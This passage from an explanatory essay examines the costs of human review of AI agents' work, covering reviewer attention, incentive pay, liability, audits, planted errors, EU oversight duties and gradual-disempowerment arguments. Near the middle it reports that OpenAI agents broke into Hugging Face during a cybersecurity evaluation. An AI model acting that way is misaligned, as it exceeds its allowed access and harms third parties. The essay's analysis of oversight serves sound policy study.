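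Better displays may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their decisions weren't meaningfully more accurate.

People also find it hard to reject a wrong answer once they have seen it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model's help raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on the questions the model had answered correctly. The gain was 5 points on the questions it had answered incorrectly, which could be due to chance.

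Data from everyday use are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Users may be approving out of habit, but most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and that users allow more autonomy as they gain experience. That could reflect carelessness or justified trust.

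Anthropic also reports that automatic approval did as well as or better than manual review on every safety measure it tested. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but it is plausible if people approve nearly everything anyway, because removing a human check that finds very little barely reduces safety.

### What it costs to keep reviewers attentive

An employer could pay reviewers to be more careful, but this gets expensive as errors become rare. Suppose that the AI is wrong with probability p, that a careful check catches an error with probability q, and that checking carefully costs the reviewer c in effort. If the reviewer receives a bonus for each correct output, a careful check raises the chance of earning it by p × q. The reviewer will therefore check carefully only if

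bonus ≥ c / (pq).

If a careful check costs the reviewer $10 in effort and catches 80% of errors, the bonus must be at least $25 when half the outputs are wrong. When only 1% are wrong, the bonus must be at least $1,250, and the employer pays it for almost every output because almost all of them are right.

Checking a random sample doesn't help, because if the employer inspects one output in ten and pays only for those, the bonus has to be ten times as large. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the cost grows without limit under any payment scheme that depends only on whether the outputs are correct, although some schemes slow the growth.

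The proof assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, and that the employer can't see how hard they work. Many professionals would check carefully without a bonus, so the $1,250 figure is an extreme case. But an employer who relies on their conscientiousness is asking them to keep looking for errors they almost never find.

### Who pays for an escaped error

So far, the employer in the invented example has paid for every escaped defect. Suppose instead that half of each $1,200 loss falls on clients or strangers. The employer can review the agent's work as before, or use its first output without any review, in which case half of the outputs are defective:

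| Cost per task | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts and reviews | $313 | $18 |
| Supervision | $75 | $75 |
| Expected losses from defects | $209 | $600 |
| Total | $597 | $693 |
| Employer's share, if others bear half the losses | $492 | $393 |

If the employer bears all the losses, review is worth the money. If others bear half of the losses, the employer saves $99 per task by skipping the review, but the total cost to everyone rises by $96. An employer minimizing its own costs will review the work only if it bears at least 75% of the losses.

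Losses can also fall on people who never dealt with the firm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Catalini and colleagues build a theory of the whole economy on this gap between private and social costs. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing grows, while the cost of checking it is

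wage × time until the result becomes clear / stock of human experience.

Tests can expose a bug in seconds, but it may take years to find out that an investment strategy is bad. When a task is cheap to automate but costs more to check than firms are willing to spend, firms use agents without checking their work. If the unchecked share of agents' work stays the same while the total grows tenfold, the losses from unchecked work also grow tenfold.

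In the model, checking can also become more expensive over time. People gain experience by doing the work and lose it as they forget or retire. If agents take over half of the work people learn from, and no other training replaces it, total experience eventually falls by half and the cost of checking doubles. In the invented example, the $162 review would cost $324, and the cost per accepted output would rise from $313 to $595.

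The growing shortage of checking follows almost directly from assuming that computing can grow without limit and human experience can't. That conclusion would change if AI could do most of the checking. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI reviewers share the agents' blind spots and create false confidence. Shared errors are a problem, but the best AI reviewer in the study by Yang and colleagues still found most of the bugs that human reviewers missed.

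### Competition between firms

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), describes how people could lose influence over society without any AI system seizing power. They argue that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work. As AI replaces that work, institutions have less need to serve those interests, and people have less power to make them do so. Competition drives the process, because a company that keeps strict human oversight would be at a disadvantage against rivals that let AI make faster decisions.

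The invented example suggests when competition would have this effect. If every firm pays for its own errors, competition favours checking, because a firm that reviews its agents' work spends $597 per task and can undercut a rival that spends $693 without review. If others bear half of the losses, the firm that skips review can undercut the one that checks.

Delayed losses have a similar effect. If a few very expensive errors account for most of the damage, a firm that skips reviews may have lower costs for years and drive careful rivals out of business before its first serious loss.

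Kulveit and colleagues also worry that people could lose control over what the economy produces and for whom, even if AI made every business decision well by ordinary measures. Making firms pay for errors would not prevent this. A critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. If checking is expensive enough to slow the use of agents, the transition may be less smooth than these scenarios assume.

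### The argument that checking costs buy time

The forum author draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same costs. Because retries and reviews make long tasks expensive, firms should prefer short tasks with frequent checks. A dangerous agent working alone for weeks would also need somebody to pay for its computing, and would probably fail before completing its plan. The author estimates that agents won't reach a 50% success rate on month-long plans until January 2029.

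That date assumes that time horizons double every seven months. If they instead keep doubling every four months, as they have more recently, they would grow from about 12 hours in early 2026 to 160 hours, or one working month, around mid-2027. Neither date is reliable, but continuing at the faster pace would remove most of the extra time. The forum author also warns that the dates would be earlier if agents could learn during a task, as people do.

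A more basic weakness is that expensive checking restrains only those who check. In the forum model, an agent with a 20-hour horizon attempts a 40-hour task. Reviewing every attempt brings the cost per success to $5,871, almost the same as the professional's $6,000. A firm that needs dependable work will probably choose shorter tasks or a professional. But someone who doesn't care about failures, or doesn't pay for them, can skip the review and run the agent for $704 per attempt, with about a one-third chance of success.

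The argument is therefore more convincing for firms that suffer from their agents' mistakes, such as a manufacturer using agents to plan its production, than for firms whose agents' mistakes mostly harm others.

### Liability and insurance

Making firms pay for the harm their agents cause would bring their costs closer to society's. In the invented example, an employer liable for the full $1,200 would go back to reviewing the agent's work. Catalini and colleagues reach the same conclusion in theory, because liability raises the amount a firm is willing to spend on checking. But liability works only if victims notice the harm, trace it to the agent and win compensation. A firm also can't pay more than it owns. If a firm has $1 million and its agents could cause $100 million of damage, it has little reason to prevent more than the first million.

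Insurance can cover losses that would bankrupt a firm, but it encourages checking only if careful firms pay lower premiums. Insurers must therefore be able to tell which firms are careful. Catalini and colleagues recommend standardised incident reports and records of agents' actions that outsiders can audit. Without these reports and records, an insurer might charge careful and careless firms the same, and insured firms would have less reason to check.

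### Audits and planted errors

Auditing a sample of finished work costs much less than reviewing all of it. An audit shows how often errors get through, but doesn't correct those outside the sample. It can also deter firms from skipping required reviews if the penalty is large enough. For example, if an employer saves $99 by skipping a review and has a 1% chance of being caught, the fine would have to be more than $9,900 to outweigh the savings.

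For individual reviewers, Yin and colleagues propose adding deliberate errors to some of the AI's outputs and paying reviewers who find them. The bonus depends on how many errors the employer plants rather than how many the AI makes. Suppose the employer plants errors in 5% of outputs, and a careful check still costs $10 in effort and catches 80% of errors. A careful reviewer earns the bonus on 4% of outputs, so a $250 bonus is enough to cover the effort. This costs the employer an average of $10 per output, however rare the AI's own errors become.

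The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the employer must remove any that the reviewer misses. They may also reduce the low-prevalence effect, because reviewers encounter errors more often. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. The only one that helped people find rare targets was inserting periods when targets were common and telling people how they had done. It also increased false alarms, which would mean more unnecessary rework for an employer.

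A simpler option is to pay workers directly for checking the AI's output. In the delegation model, this reward led more workers to check and reduced the harm from over-delegation. But an employer who can observe only how long a review takes may end up paying for time in which workers don't actually check anything.

### Legal duties of oversight

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act, passed in 2024, set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

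A legal duty can stop a firm from removing human reviewers, but it can't make them attentive. If the law requires only that a person approve each output, a firm can comply by having someone click a button hundreds of times a day. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* calls approval without comprehension meaningless and proposes auditing whether people understand the AI-written work they approve. Such audits would test oversight more strictly, but they would also add to the cost of checking.

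### Making checks cheaper

Employers are less tempted to skip checking when it is cheaper. In the invented example, an employer who bears half the losses skips a 65-minute review that costs $162. If a 42-minute review worked equally well, it would cost $105, and the employer would have no financial reason to skip it. Firms could make checking cheaper by having agents cite their evidence, running automatic tests or sending reviewers only the doubtful cases.

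Sending only doubtful cases to a person is risky if the AI that selects them misses many errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it was assumed to be able to detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target, and adding ordinary review of other cases raised that to 25. When the AI flagged every detectable error, adding ordinary review still raised the number from 21 to 27, because it found errors in cases the AI had not flagged.
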